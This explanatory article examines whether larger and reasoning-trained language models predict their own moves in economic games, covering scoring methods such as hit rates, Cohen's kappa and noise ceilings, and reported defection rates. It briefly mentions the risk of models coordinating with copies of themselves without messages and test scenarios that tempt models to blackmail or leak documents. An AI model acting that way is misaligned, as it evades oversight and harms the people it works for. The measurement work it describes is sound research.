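# Do larger and reasoning-trained language models predict their own moves in economic games more accurately?

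## The three games and the self-prediction test

A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers now give these models the small games that economists use to study cooperation and fairness in people. The model reads the rules and the points for each outcome, then chooses a move. Researchers can also ask the model what it would do in the game, without having it play. Its answer is a self-prediction, the move it makes when it plays is its actual move, and consistency is how well the two match. Developers keep building larger models, and since late 2024 they have also trained models to reason at length before answering, which raises the question of whether consistency rises with either change.

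If a model's predictions reliably matched its behavior, people could ask it how it would behave in an unusual situation instead of building the situation and watching. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the benefits of models that can report on themselves. It also mentions the risk that such a model might coordinate with copies of itself without sending any message. A prisoner's dilemma between two copies is about the simplest case where that could happen.

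### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting pays more in both cases, so a player who cares only about points defects whatever they expect the other to do. Two such players earn 1 each, less than the 3 each they would earn if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither player can do better by changing only their own move. According to the Stanford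 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any four payoffs define the game as long as defecting alone pays most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner. The experimenters double whatever a player gives. If both players give, each finishes with 200 points, and if both keep, each finishes with 100. If only one gives, the keeper finishes with 300 and the giver with nothing. The payoffs are in the same order as in the table, but giving always lowers a player's own payoff by 100 points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers it by 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator.

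All of this applies to a game played once. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can use a move to reward or punish what the other did earlier, so steady cooperation may benefit even a selfish player. A self-prediction for a repeated game therefore has to specify the history, because "I would cooperate" means little without knowing what the partner did in the last round.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a self-interested proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. On a $10 sum in whole dollars, EconPort's *Ultimatum Game* puts the self-interested solution at an offer of zero if the responder accepts when indifferent, and at $1 otherwise. Guth, Schmittberger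 and Schwarze (1982) ran the first laboratory version in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, and later experiments have repeatedly shown that, contrary to this solution, responders turn down small offers.

Many experiments ask the responder for a minimum acceptable offer instead of showing them one offer at a time. If the sum is 100 points and the responder sets a minimum of 30, they get 0 from an offer of 20, when a minimum of 1 would have earned them 20. They get 40 from an offer of 40 with either minimum. A minimum of 30 can only lose them points, so the self-interested answer is 0 or 1, which differ only when the offer is zero and the responder gets nothing either way. The proposer's choice is harder because it depends on a guess about what responders will accept. Suppose a proposer thinks that half of all responders would accept 20 and that 95% would accept 40. Offering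 20 earns 80 × 0.5 = 40 points on average, and offering 40 earns 60 × 0.95 = 57, so a purely selfish proposer can still offer 40.

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In Li and Shirado's version there are four players with 100 points each. The experimenters double everything the players put into a common project and split the result equally among all four, contributors or not. If a player contributes c points, the player ends up with

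100 − c + (2 × total contributions) / 4.

Each point a player puts in comes back to that player as half a point, and the other three get half a point each. The group gains and the contributor loses. Li and Shirado allowed only two choices, all 100 points or none:

| Others who contribute | You contribute | You keep your points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

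In every row, a player who keeps their points finishes with 50 more than if they had contributed them, so four selfish players keep everything and finish with 100 each, while four contributors finish with 200 each. Individual and group interests conflict in this way whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. With a multiplier of 4 in a group of four, contributors would get back every point they put in.

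Li and Shirado's prompts told the models that good strategies, the level of trust and any future interaction were all uncertain. A model might reasonably treat the game as the possible start of a longer relationship, and giving in that case is not obviously a mistake. The self-interested solution is a useful reference point, but a self-prediction is correct when it matches the model's move, whether or not the move is a good one.

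### Sampling, scale and reasoning

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a number called the temperature. If a model can answer only "A" or "B" and A's score is one unit higher, the model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, about 88% at temperature 0.5, and about 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, so the model answers A every time, or nearly every time, since tiny numerical differences between runs can change which token scores highest when the scores are close.

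A model's "actual move" is therefore usually a spread of moves. Li and Shirado ran every model 100 times on every game, and OpenAI's o1 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma but gave its points away in 16 of its 100 runs. When a model writes out its reasoning first, chance can affect the move long before the last word, because an unlikely token near the beginning can change the whole argument. Binder and colleagues dealt with this variation in two ways. They compared self-predictions with the single answer a model gives at temperature 0, and they tested whether models could predict their own distribution of answers at temperature 1.

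A model's scale is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Meta publishes the sizes of its Llama models, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their main commercial models. The best available substitute for those is a model's place in its developer's range, from the small, cheap model to the large, expensive one. This ranks the models but does not show how much larger one is than another. It also mixes size with other differences, since the large model may have had different training data and a different final round of training. Release date is an even poorer guide, because a newer model can be smaller than the one it replaces. Of the models that Binder and colleagues tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 70B), only Llama has a published size, so nobody can plot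 their results against parameter count.

Reasoning training is a kind of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, for example in mathematics or programming, and writes long reasoning before each answer. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early models trained this way. A reasoning mode is a setting that controls whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Switching it on or off doesn't change the parameters.

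Li and Shirado's comparisons cover both reasoning training and reasoning modes. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o with o1, which are separate models. A gap between V3 and R1 may come from reasoning training if the two are otherwise alike, which Li and Shirado assume because the release dates are close. They also ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "extended thinking" off and on. The trained model is the same in both settings, so that gap shows the effect of writing before answering rather than of training. They also instructed GPT-4o to produce a fixed number of reasoning steps, which changes only the prompt.

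### The test itself

Binder and colleagues describe a clean form of the self-prediction test. The researcher starts with an ordinary prompt, such as the rules of a game followed by a request for a move. In one conversation, the researcher asks the model what it would answer if given this prompt. In a separate conversation, the same model answers the prompt itself. The researcher compares the two answers and repeats the procedure over many prompts. The conversations have to be separate because otherwise the model could match its prediction by copying it from the earlier text.

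For the ultimatum game, a pair of prompts could look like this. The wording is an illustration that puts Li and Shirado's rules into Binder and colleagues' frame, and neither team ran it in this form. The game prompt reads:

> You and another participant have 100 points to share. The other participant will offer you some of them. What is the smallest offer you will take, from 0 to 100? If the offer falls short of your number, neither of you gets anything.

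The self-prediction prompt, in its own conversation, reads:

> Suppose you were asked the following: [the game prompt, word for word]. Would the number in your answer be 30 or higher? Reply yes or no.

If the model replies "yes" and then plays 25, the self-prediction was wrong.

The test asks whether the number reaches 30, instead of asking for the number, because of a problem that Binder and colleagues point out. A model can answer "what would your output be?" by ignoring the hypothetical frame and responding to the prompt inside it. It would then be playing the game a second time instead of predicting its move. Binder and colleagues therefore ask about a property of the answer. Their tasks included completing a sentence, continuing a number sequence and choosing between two business options, and they asked for the second character of the answer, whether the number was even, or whether the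 choice was the wealth-seeking one. This precaution is harder to apply to games. A prisoner's dilemma has only two possible answers, so nearly any question about the answer reveals the move. Asking which choice leaves the partner with more points adds only one small step.

Binder and colleagues also did not let the models write out reasoning before a self-prediction, because they hypothesized that basic self-knowledge does not need it. With reasoning-trained models, an experimenter has to decide separately whether to allow reasoning in the self-prediction and in the game. If the model reasons only in the game, it has to predict the conclusion of reasoning it has not yet written. If it reasons in both, it can work through the whole game during the self-prediction and report the result.

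People have no money in front of them when they say what they would do with $100, but they do when they play. A language model reads and writes text in both conversations and is paid in neither, so only the framing separates the hypothetical game from the real one. Some agreement between a model's predictions and its moves should therefore be easy to achieve, which makes a mismatch more interesting.

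### Predictions, promises, values and beliefs

Models make several other kinds of statement around a game that are easy to confuse with self-predictions. One is a promise, such as telling the other player "I will cooperate" before a prisoner's dilemma. The other player may act on the promise, so a selfish player has a reason to make it and then break it. A broken promise is evidence about honesty, but it doesn't show that the model fails to predict itself, because the model could still have accurately told a researcher in a separate conversation that it would defect.

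A model's statement that cooperation is better than exploitation expresses a value, so no single move can make it false. For example, a model may rate fairness highly and still correctly predict that it will keep all its points in a public goods game with strangers.

A belief about the opponent, such as "the other player will probably defect", can be right or wrong independently of any self-prediction, but the two are connected because a move often depends on such a belief. The proposer above offered 40 only because of what they expected responders to accept. If a model expects generous partners when it answers the hypothetical question and stingy ones when it plays, its self-prediction may fail even though its way of choosing has not changed.

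Whether a stated minimum acceptable offer is a move or a self-prediction depends on whether the statement itself determines the payoffs. "I would refuse anything under 30" sounds like a self-prediction, but in Li and Shirado's game it is the move, because the rules automatically apply the number to whatever the partner offers. The same sentence would be a self-prediction in an experiment where the responder names a minimum in one conversation and faces a real offer of 20 in another. The response to that offer would show whether the prediction was right.

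Suppose a developer's small model predicts its own move correctly in 60 games out of 100, and its large reasoning-trained model does so in 90. The larger model may score higher because it knows something about its own tendencies that nobody else could learn from the same information. But it may simply make the same move every time, which is easy for anyone to predict. In Li and Shirado's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 kept its points in all 100 of its prisoner's dilemmas and all 100 of its public goods games, so a person who had never used R1 could have predicted every one of those moves with the rule "it keeps the points". The larger model may also be better at solving the game, so that it reaches the same answer whether it is playing or imagining that it plays. Or it may know well how AI assistants in general behave, and be a typical one.

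## How a consistency score can rise without self-knowledge

Suppose a model plays the prisoner's dilemma many times under the same prompt, cooperating with probability p and otherwise defecting. Suppose it can also report p perfectly. Nobody could know more in advance about its behavior under that prompt, because random token sampling determines each move. Its hit rate, the share of predictions that match the actual move, still depends heavily on p.

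### Two models with equal self-knowledge

In a separate conversation, the researcher asks the model for its move, and the model answers "cooperate" with probability q. A hit occurs when prediction and move are both "cooperate", which has probability qp, or both "defect", which has probability (1 − q)(1 − p). So

hit rate = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

A model that knows p might always predict its likelier move, so that q is 1 or 0 and the hit rate is max(p, 1 − p). No predictor can do better, because the hit rate is linear in q and is therefore highest at q = 0 or q = 1. The model might instead predict cooperation as often as it cooperates (q = p), which gives a hit rate of p² + (1 − p)². The table compares a model that cooperates in 60% of its games with one that cooperates in 2%.

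| Probability of cooperating | Hit rate if it names its likelier move | Hit rate if it samples its own policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.96 |

The two models know their own policies equally well, but their hit rates differ by about 40 points. The same effect appears in Li and Shirado's counts for real models, where o1 gave in 16 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. It could therefore expect a hit rate of at most about 0.84, or 0.73 if it sampled its predictions from its own policy. DeepSeek-R1 never gave, so it could reach 1.00.

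A high hit rate in repeatable play is still informative, because a basic error about oneself would lower the score sharply. If the 2% cooperator always predicted cooperation, it would score 0.02, while the 60% cooperator would still score 0.40 if it always predicted defection. But anyone who has watched a few repeatable games can also predict the moves, so Binder and colleagues compare every self-prediction with a baseline that always names the most common answer to that type of question. If a model's answers are even numbers 80% of the time, the baseline scores 80%, and the model must score higher to pass the test.

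The probability p has to refer to one exact wording of the prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested models on matching pennies, a game where one player wins if the two players' actions match and the other wins if they differ. In the version with symmetric prizes, Google's Gemma 4 31B, playing the matching side after written reasoning, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. The prompts listed the actions in each order equally often, so each action's pooled share was 50%. Judging by that pooled share, no predictor could beat a coin flip, but predicting the first-listed action would have been right every time.

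### Correcting for chance

Researchers often adjust agreement scores with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two raters. As *Judging the Judges* (2024) sets it out, the formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each kept their own overall frequencies of answers but their answers were unrelated. Here the raters are the model when it predicts and the model when it plays. If the model cooperates with probability p and samples from that same policy in both conversations, the observed agreement is p² + (1 − p)². The chance agreement is the same number, so kappa is 0 for both the 60% cooperator and the 2% cooperator, even though the 2% cooperator has higher raw agreement.

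Under a single prompt, the prediction and the move are independent draws however often the model predicts each move, so observed agreement equals chance agreement. Kappa is therefore 0 whether the model's predictions match its policy exactly or reverse it. If the model always makes the same move and always predicts it, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0).

Kappa becomes informative when researchers pool many situations in which the model's moves differ. Suppose a model cooperates in 50 situations and defects in 50 others, and predicts 45 of each correctly. Observed agreement is 0.90 and chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.80, which reflects the model's ability to tell the two kinds of situation apart.

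Kappa depends on how common each move is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa is 0.18 when 52 of the agreements are "yes" and one is "no", but 0.77 when 27 are "yes" and 26 are "no". *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares where two AI providers' product recommendations fail, reports 95.1% agreement but a kappa of only 0.29, because about 96% of each provider's failures fell into the same category and chance agreement was already 93.0%.

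*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa treats expertise as luck when two raters both choose the common category because they correctly recognize that it is common. The same objection applies to self-prediction, where a model that correctly reports "I almost always defect" gets almost no credit for saying something true and possibly important about itself.

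### Asking for a probability

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by asking the model, "If you played this game 100 times, in how many would you cooperate?" The score is the error |f − p|, where f is the answer as a fraction and p is the model's actual cooperation rate, so lower is better. A model that cooperates 60% of the time and answers 60 has an error of 0, as does one that cooperates 2% of the time and answers 2. If they instead round to their likelier moves and answer 100 and 0, the errors are 0.40 and 0.02. A model that mixes its moves therefore now scores better if it knows how often it cooperates.

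The researcher doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a number of plays, n. The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 20 plays, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.11 for the mixed model (p = 0.6) and about 0.03 for the repeatable one (p = 0.02). Even a perfect forecast therefore appears to miss by about 0.09 on average for the mixed model and 0.03 for the repeatable one. The repeatable model thus keeps a little of its old advantage in small samples, but this shrinks as the researcher adds plays. At 500 plays the standard errors are 0.022 and 0.006. Foster also allowed for sampling error when he told models to choose actions with prescribed probabilities. He calculated that a model that followed the instruction perfectly would still show an average error of about 2.5 percentage points with 120 decisions per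 probability, and 1.3 points with 480.

Another reason to ask a model for a probability is that current chat models are bad at producing random answers in given proportions, even when they can state the proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to pick one of two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It picked the likelier option in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution in one reply, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one draw at a time. So a model that answers "cooperate" every time a researcher asks "what would you do?" may still have an accurate idea of a mixed policy. However, the prompts supplied the distributions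 in these tasks, whereas a model's own policy in a game does not come from the prompt. Only an experiment on models' own play can show whether they can describe that policy.

In part of their study, Binder and colleagues instead sampled 20 answers and 20 self-predictions at temperature 1 for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the two distributions. A model that cooperates 60% of the time and samples its predictions from the same policy would score perfectly on this measure, although its individual predictions would match its moves only 52% of the time.

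### The noise ceiling

A researcher can check whether a model's forecasts rise and fall with its behavior across situations, rather than scoring each situation separately. The usual measure is the correlation r, which is 1 when the two move in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses r as its main score for language models that forecast how often they will do things such as give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer.

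Random variation in measured behavior limits how high r can go, even for a perfect predictor. That limit is the noise ceiling. If the true rates vary across situations with variance V, and each measured rate comes from n plays, then

ceiling = √( V / (V + average of p(1 − p)/n) ).

Suppose the two models from before face two kinds of situation equally often. The first model cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first kind and 0.7 in the second, so it averages 0.6. The second model cooperates with probability 0 in the first kind and 0.04 in the second, so it averages 0.02.

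| Average cooperation | Best possible hit rate | Best possible r, 20 plays | Best possible r, 200 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

With 20 plays per situation, a perfect self-predictor whose play is repeatable gets a much higher hit rate but a lower correlation than one whose play varies more. A researcher comparing the two could report either as the better predictor of itself, depending on the measure, even though both predict themselves perfectly.

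In practice nobody knows V, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the data. They split the plays for each situation into two halves and correlate the rates in the two halves across situations. Each half is noisier than the whole, so they correct the correlation r with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), and take the square root to get the ceiling. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text changes models' answers, using 20 trials per question with the text and 20 without. It found split-half correlations averaging 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.50 on another. A correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.67 after the correction, which gives a ceiling of 0.82. The other common method, according to *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), subtracts the noise variance, divided by the number of trials, from the total variance.

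When a model always makes the same move, the correlation r is undefined, because its formula divides by the spread of the behavior across situations, which is zero. Blandfort and Pawar had to drop nine combinations of model and test because the model never showed the behavior in any test condition. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in a set of scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail people or leak documents. They also dropped cases where random variation accounts for more than half the variance in measured rates. At 20 plays, that rule would remove both models in the table above.

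Dropping constant cases is reasonable, since they have no ordering to predict, but it makes models harder to compare. If larger models play more uniformly, the largest ones are dropped from the average first. Scoring the undefined cases as 0 would be worse, because the most predictable players would then look like the poorest self-predictors. As play becomes more uniform, the hit rate climbs toward 1, while the correlation becomes harder to measure and eventually undefined.

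A model's best possible hit rate and best possible correlation diverge when it makes the same move in every situation. Repeatability within each situation is not enough, since a model that always cooperates after its partner cooperated and always defects after its partner defected is perfectly repeatable, yet both of its best possible scores are 1. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the forecasts. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 for a model whose true rates are 0.4 and 0.2 correlate perfectly with its behavior but are each 0.5 too high. Blandfort and Pawar therefore report the average error alongside r.

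Economists who test theories of human choice face the same problem and have a useful way of putting scores on one scale. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out that prediction accuracy can't show how good a theory is until one knows the best accuracy the data permit, and applies the idea to people's first moves in games, among other problems. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives the measure as

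completeness = (baseline error − predictor's error) / (baseline error − best possible error).

Suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.9 after a cooperative move and 0.2 after a defection, and sees equal numbers of both. A baseline that always predicts "cooperate" is wrong 45% of the time. The best possible predictor, which predicts "cooperate" after cooperation and "defect" after defection, is wrong 15% of the time. If the model's self-predictions are wrong 25% of the time, they close (0.45 − 0.25) / (0.45 − 0.15), or two thirds, of the gap between the baseline and the best predictor. If a model always defects, a baseline that always predicts "defect" is never wrong, so there is no gap to measure.

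### Offers and contributions

An ultimatum offer or a contribution to a public good can be any number from 0 to 100, so exact agreement is a poor score. It counts a model that forecasts 49 and offers 50 as wrong, though the forecast is nearly right. Scoring the distance in points between forecast and move avoids this problem, but it also favors models whose play varies less. If a model offers 40 in half its games and 50 in the other half, any single forecast between 40 and 50 misses by 5 points on average, while a model that always offers 50 can forecast its offer with no error.

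Asking for the average offer helps when a model alternates between 40 and 50, since a forecast of 45 would be exactly right. But a model that contributes all 100 points in half its public goods games and nothing in the rest averages 50, and the forecast "about 50" would describe a contribution it never makes. A fuller method extends the probability question to every number from 1 to 100, comparing the forecast chance that the offer reaches that number with the share of actual offers that do. The sum of the absolute differences is the average number of points by which the forecast offers would have to shift to match the actual ones. For the model that alternates between 40 and 50, a forecast of "40 or 50, equally often" scores 0 and a forecast of "always 45" scores 5. In an all-or-nothing game the sum is 100 × |f − p|, where f is the forecast chance of contributing everything and p is the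 share of games in which the model does.

If a model forecasts a minimum acceptable offer of 0 and its actual minimum is 1, the two differ only for an offer of zero, so the miss should count for very little. Some models' minimums don't vary. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the GPT model it tested accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations. The model could easily have predicted that number, but so could anyone who had seen a few runs.

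### Four explanations of a good score

Better scoring removes some of the advantage of repeatable play, but it doesn't show which explanation of a good score is right. For each of the four explanations, the table lists an observation that we wouldn't expect under the other three.

| Explanation | How it produces a good score | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge specific to the model | The model can report tendencies that others couldn't infer from the same information | It forecasts its own moves better than an equally informed outside predictor does, especially where its moves differ from other models' |
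| Generic forecast | The model describes how AI assistants usually play, and it is a typical assistant | A question about "a capable AI assistant" gets forecasts that are just as accurate, and the forecasts fit other models equally well |
| Working the game out again | The model solves the game while predicting, by the same steps it uses when playing | Accuracy drops when the researcher removes written reasoning from the prediction only, and an equally capable outsider that solves the game does as well |
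| Repeatable play | The model makes nearly the same move every time | A rule that names its commonest move does as well, and its lead over other models disappears when their play is equally repeatable |

In their main comparison, Blandfort and Pawar asked each model about its own behavior, then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", with the same information. The generic answers predicted the model's behavior about as well as its answers about itself. This control is easy to run, and without it a researcher can't distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge learned from text about chatbots.

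Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior and worried that the training might have made that behavior more predictable. So they resampled the prompts until the answers before and after training had similar entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the possible options. Their results held.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Repeatable play makes each of the others more likely to succeed, and a model may start from a generic forecast and adjust it with something it knows about itself. Working the game out again is the hardest case to classify, because a model that silently runs its own decision process while predicting is using something that outsiders lack. Binder and colleagues suggest that this kind of self-simulation explains their results. Researchers dispute whether it counts as introspection. Even a real advantage over outsiders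 needs careful interpretation because, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes, a model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other predictor.

How well a test can separate these explanations depends on the game. A model that works out the payoffs of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma will predict "defect". If most reasoning models defect, a generic forecast about them will also be "defect", and so will a rule based on the model's past moves. If researchers had asked DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own play, a correct answer would have fitted all four rows of the table. Li and Shirado's public goods game has the same limitation. These games separate the explanations better when a model cooperates against its own interest, because solving the game then gives the wrong forecast.

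An ultimatum offer is a better test, because the payoffs alone don't determine it. Suppose a model usually offers 30 points out of 100, while most assistants offer 50. A generic forecast would be 50. A model that calculates the best offer from the earlier example's guesses about responders (half accept 20, and 95% accept 40) would forecast 40, and one that assumes purely selfish responders would forecast 0 or 1. A forecast of 30 would suggest that the model knows something about its own habits, or at least that it makes the same guesses about responders when it predicts as when it plays. The researcher could then change the sum or the description of the partner and see whether the forecast still changes with the offer.

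This works only if models differ. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, how closely models' fairness matched people's varied with the model and the prompt, which is encouraging. A model that always splits the money evenly would be as uninformative as R1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The responder's side may also be less useful, since the GPT model above always chose a minimum of $1, which is also the selfish solution.

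A researcher can also change a game so that a different choice earns the most. In the four-player public goods game, a player earns more by keeping everything when the multiplier is 2, but more by contributing when it is 6, because each point contributed then returns one and a half to that player. A model that solves the game again while predicting its move should switch its forecast at a multiplier of around 4. A model that relies on a general impression of assistants as generous or selfish need not switch there.

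### Reasoning when predicting and when playing

Researchers can let a model write out its reasoning before it predicts, before it plays, in both conversations or in neither, and each combination is a different test.

| | Plays without reasoning | Plays after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts without reasoning | A quick forecast of a quick move. The model may be able to run the choice internally. | A quick forecast of where a long argument will end. The model needs some idea of its usual conclusion. |
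| Predicts after reasoning | A careful forecast of a quick move. The model may predict a better-considered choice than it makes. | A careful forecast of a careful move. The model can write out the whole argument twice. |

A high consistency score is the weakest evidence of self-knowledge when the model reasons both before predicting and before playing, because the prediction is correct whenever both lines of reasoning lead to the same move. If o1's reasoning varied as much when predicting as when playing, its predictions would match its moves in roughly 73% of prisoner's dilemmas.

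Binder and colleagues' results are relevant to a model that reasons when it plays but not when it predicts. Even their trained models failed to beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer when predicting properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. A move made after several pages of reasoning is a similar target, but a prisoner's dilemma has only two possible moves, so a generic forecast or a habit of always defecting may be enough to predict it correctly.

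A model's forecast can get worse if it reasons before predicting but not before playing. In another version of matching pennies, Foster raised the matching player's prize for one of the two actions. When Gemma 4 reasoned in writing first, it chose the high-prize action in all 40 replies under 65 of the 72 prompt versions with raised prizes. When it had to answer at once, with a base prize of $100 and a raised prize of $400, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster did not ask for self-predictions, but a model that predicted the high-prize action after reasoning and then played the first-listed action would be wrong in the half of the wordings that list the high-prize action second.

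These combinations matter when comparing older chat models with reasoning-trained ones, because the chat model will usually predict and play without reasoning, while the reasoning model will do both with it. The reasoning model could then score higher because of its training, the extra writing in its prediction, or a change in its moves. Blandfort and Pawar treat a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two separate targets, so they never score a prediction made in one setting against behavior in the other. This suits their purpose but covers only the two matching combinations. Where the developer allows reasoning to be switched off, a researcher can run all four combinations with the same parameters and see how much of the score depends on the chance to think the game through before predicting.

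## What larger and reasoning-trained models play

A model can mispredict its own moves when its play changes but its description of itself doesn't. For example, a new model might learn from text about older assistants that assistants cooperate, and still predict cooperation after reasoning training has made it defect. How much less accurate its predictions become depends on how far its moves shift and in which games. Several teams have measured the moves, but none asked the models to predict them.

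### Writing out reasoning before the move

Li and Shirado tested models from five developers, with 100 separate runs per model and game. The ultimatum column shows the average minimum offer each model would accept, out of 100 points.

| Model | Gives in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in the public goods game | Minimum in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 10.0 |
| o1 | 16 | 20 | 6.8 |
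| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 2 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 21.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 100 | 99 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 96 | 93 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 100 | 64 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 0 | 0 | 21.2 |

In every pair, the reasoning model gives less often than the other model, but in the prisoner's dilemma the size of the drop ranges from 3 runs in 100 to all 100. DeepSeek-V3 kept its points in 97 of 100 runs, so R1 could give in at most 3 fewer.

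The models show no common direction in the ultimatum game. R1's minimum acceptable offer was about 22, far above the selfish answer of 0 or 1 and more than twice V3's, although R1 never gave anything in the prisoner's dilemma. It also gave away an average of 28 of its 100 points in the dictator game, where one player divides the sum and the other has no say. Anyone who concluded from the prisoner's dilemma that R1 was selfish would predict its play in the other two games badly.

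Only the Claude and Qwen pairs compare the same trained model with its reasoning mode on and off. Both models had reasoning training, but with the mode off, each gave its points in all 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so that training alone did not make their moves without written reasoning selfish. With the mode on, Qwen gave its points in none of the 100 games, while Claude still did in 96. The effect of written reasoning on cooperation evidently depends on what the model writes, and the rest of its training influences that.

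Writing out reasoning can also change how a model without reasoning training plays. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered in one step. When Li and Shirado made it write five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer cut the rate by a similar amount. In one five-step run, the last step was about uncertainty and maximizing self-interest. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 may therefore come from written reasoning rather than reasoning training, but the share is unknown because OpenAI has not published how the two models are related. DeepSeek has said that it trained R1 from the same base model as V3, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison between separate models, but it is also the pair where cooperation was already low.

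A longer game gave similar results, with one exception. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into that group's pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. Only one of the groups then let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for.

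| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The first four models have no reasoning training, and all of them contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. But the three o3-mini rows are one trained model at three reasoning settings, and its average contribution rises with more reasoning, the opposite of what happened to GPT-4o. The evidence is thin, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort, against five for the others. In that single high-effort run, 66% of o3-mini's contributions were 15 tokens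 or more and 30% were 5 or less, so few were close to the average of 12.6. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly stuck to a fixed contribution, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened.

More recent models seem to defect even without reasoning, at least when the prompt tells them to look after themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played four one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, in every match-up, three times each. All of them except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

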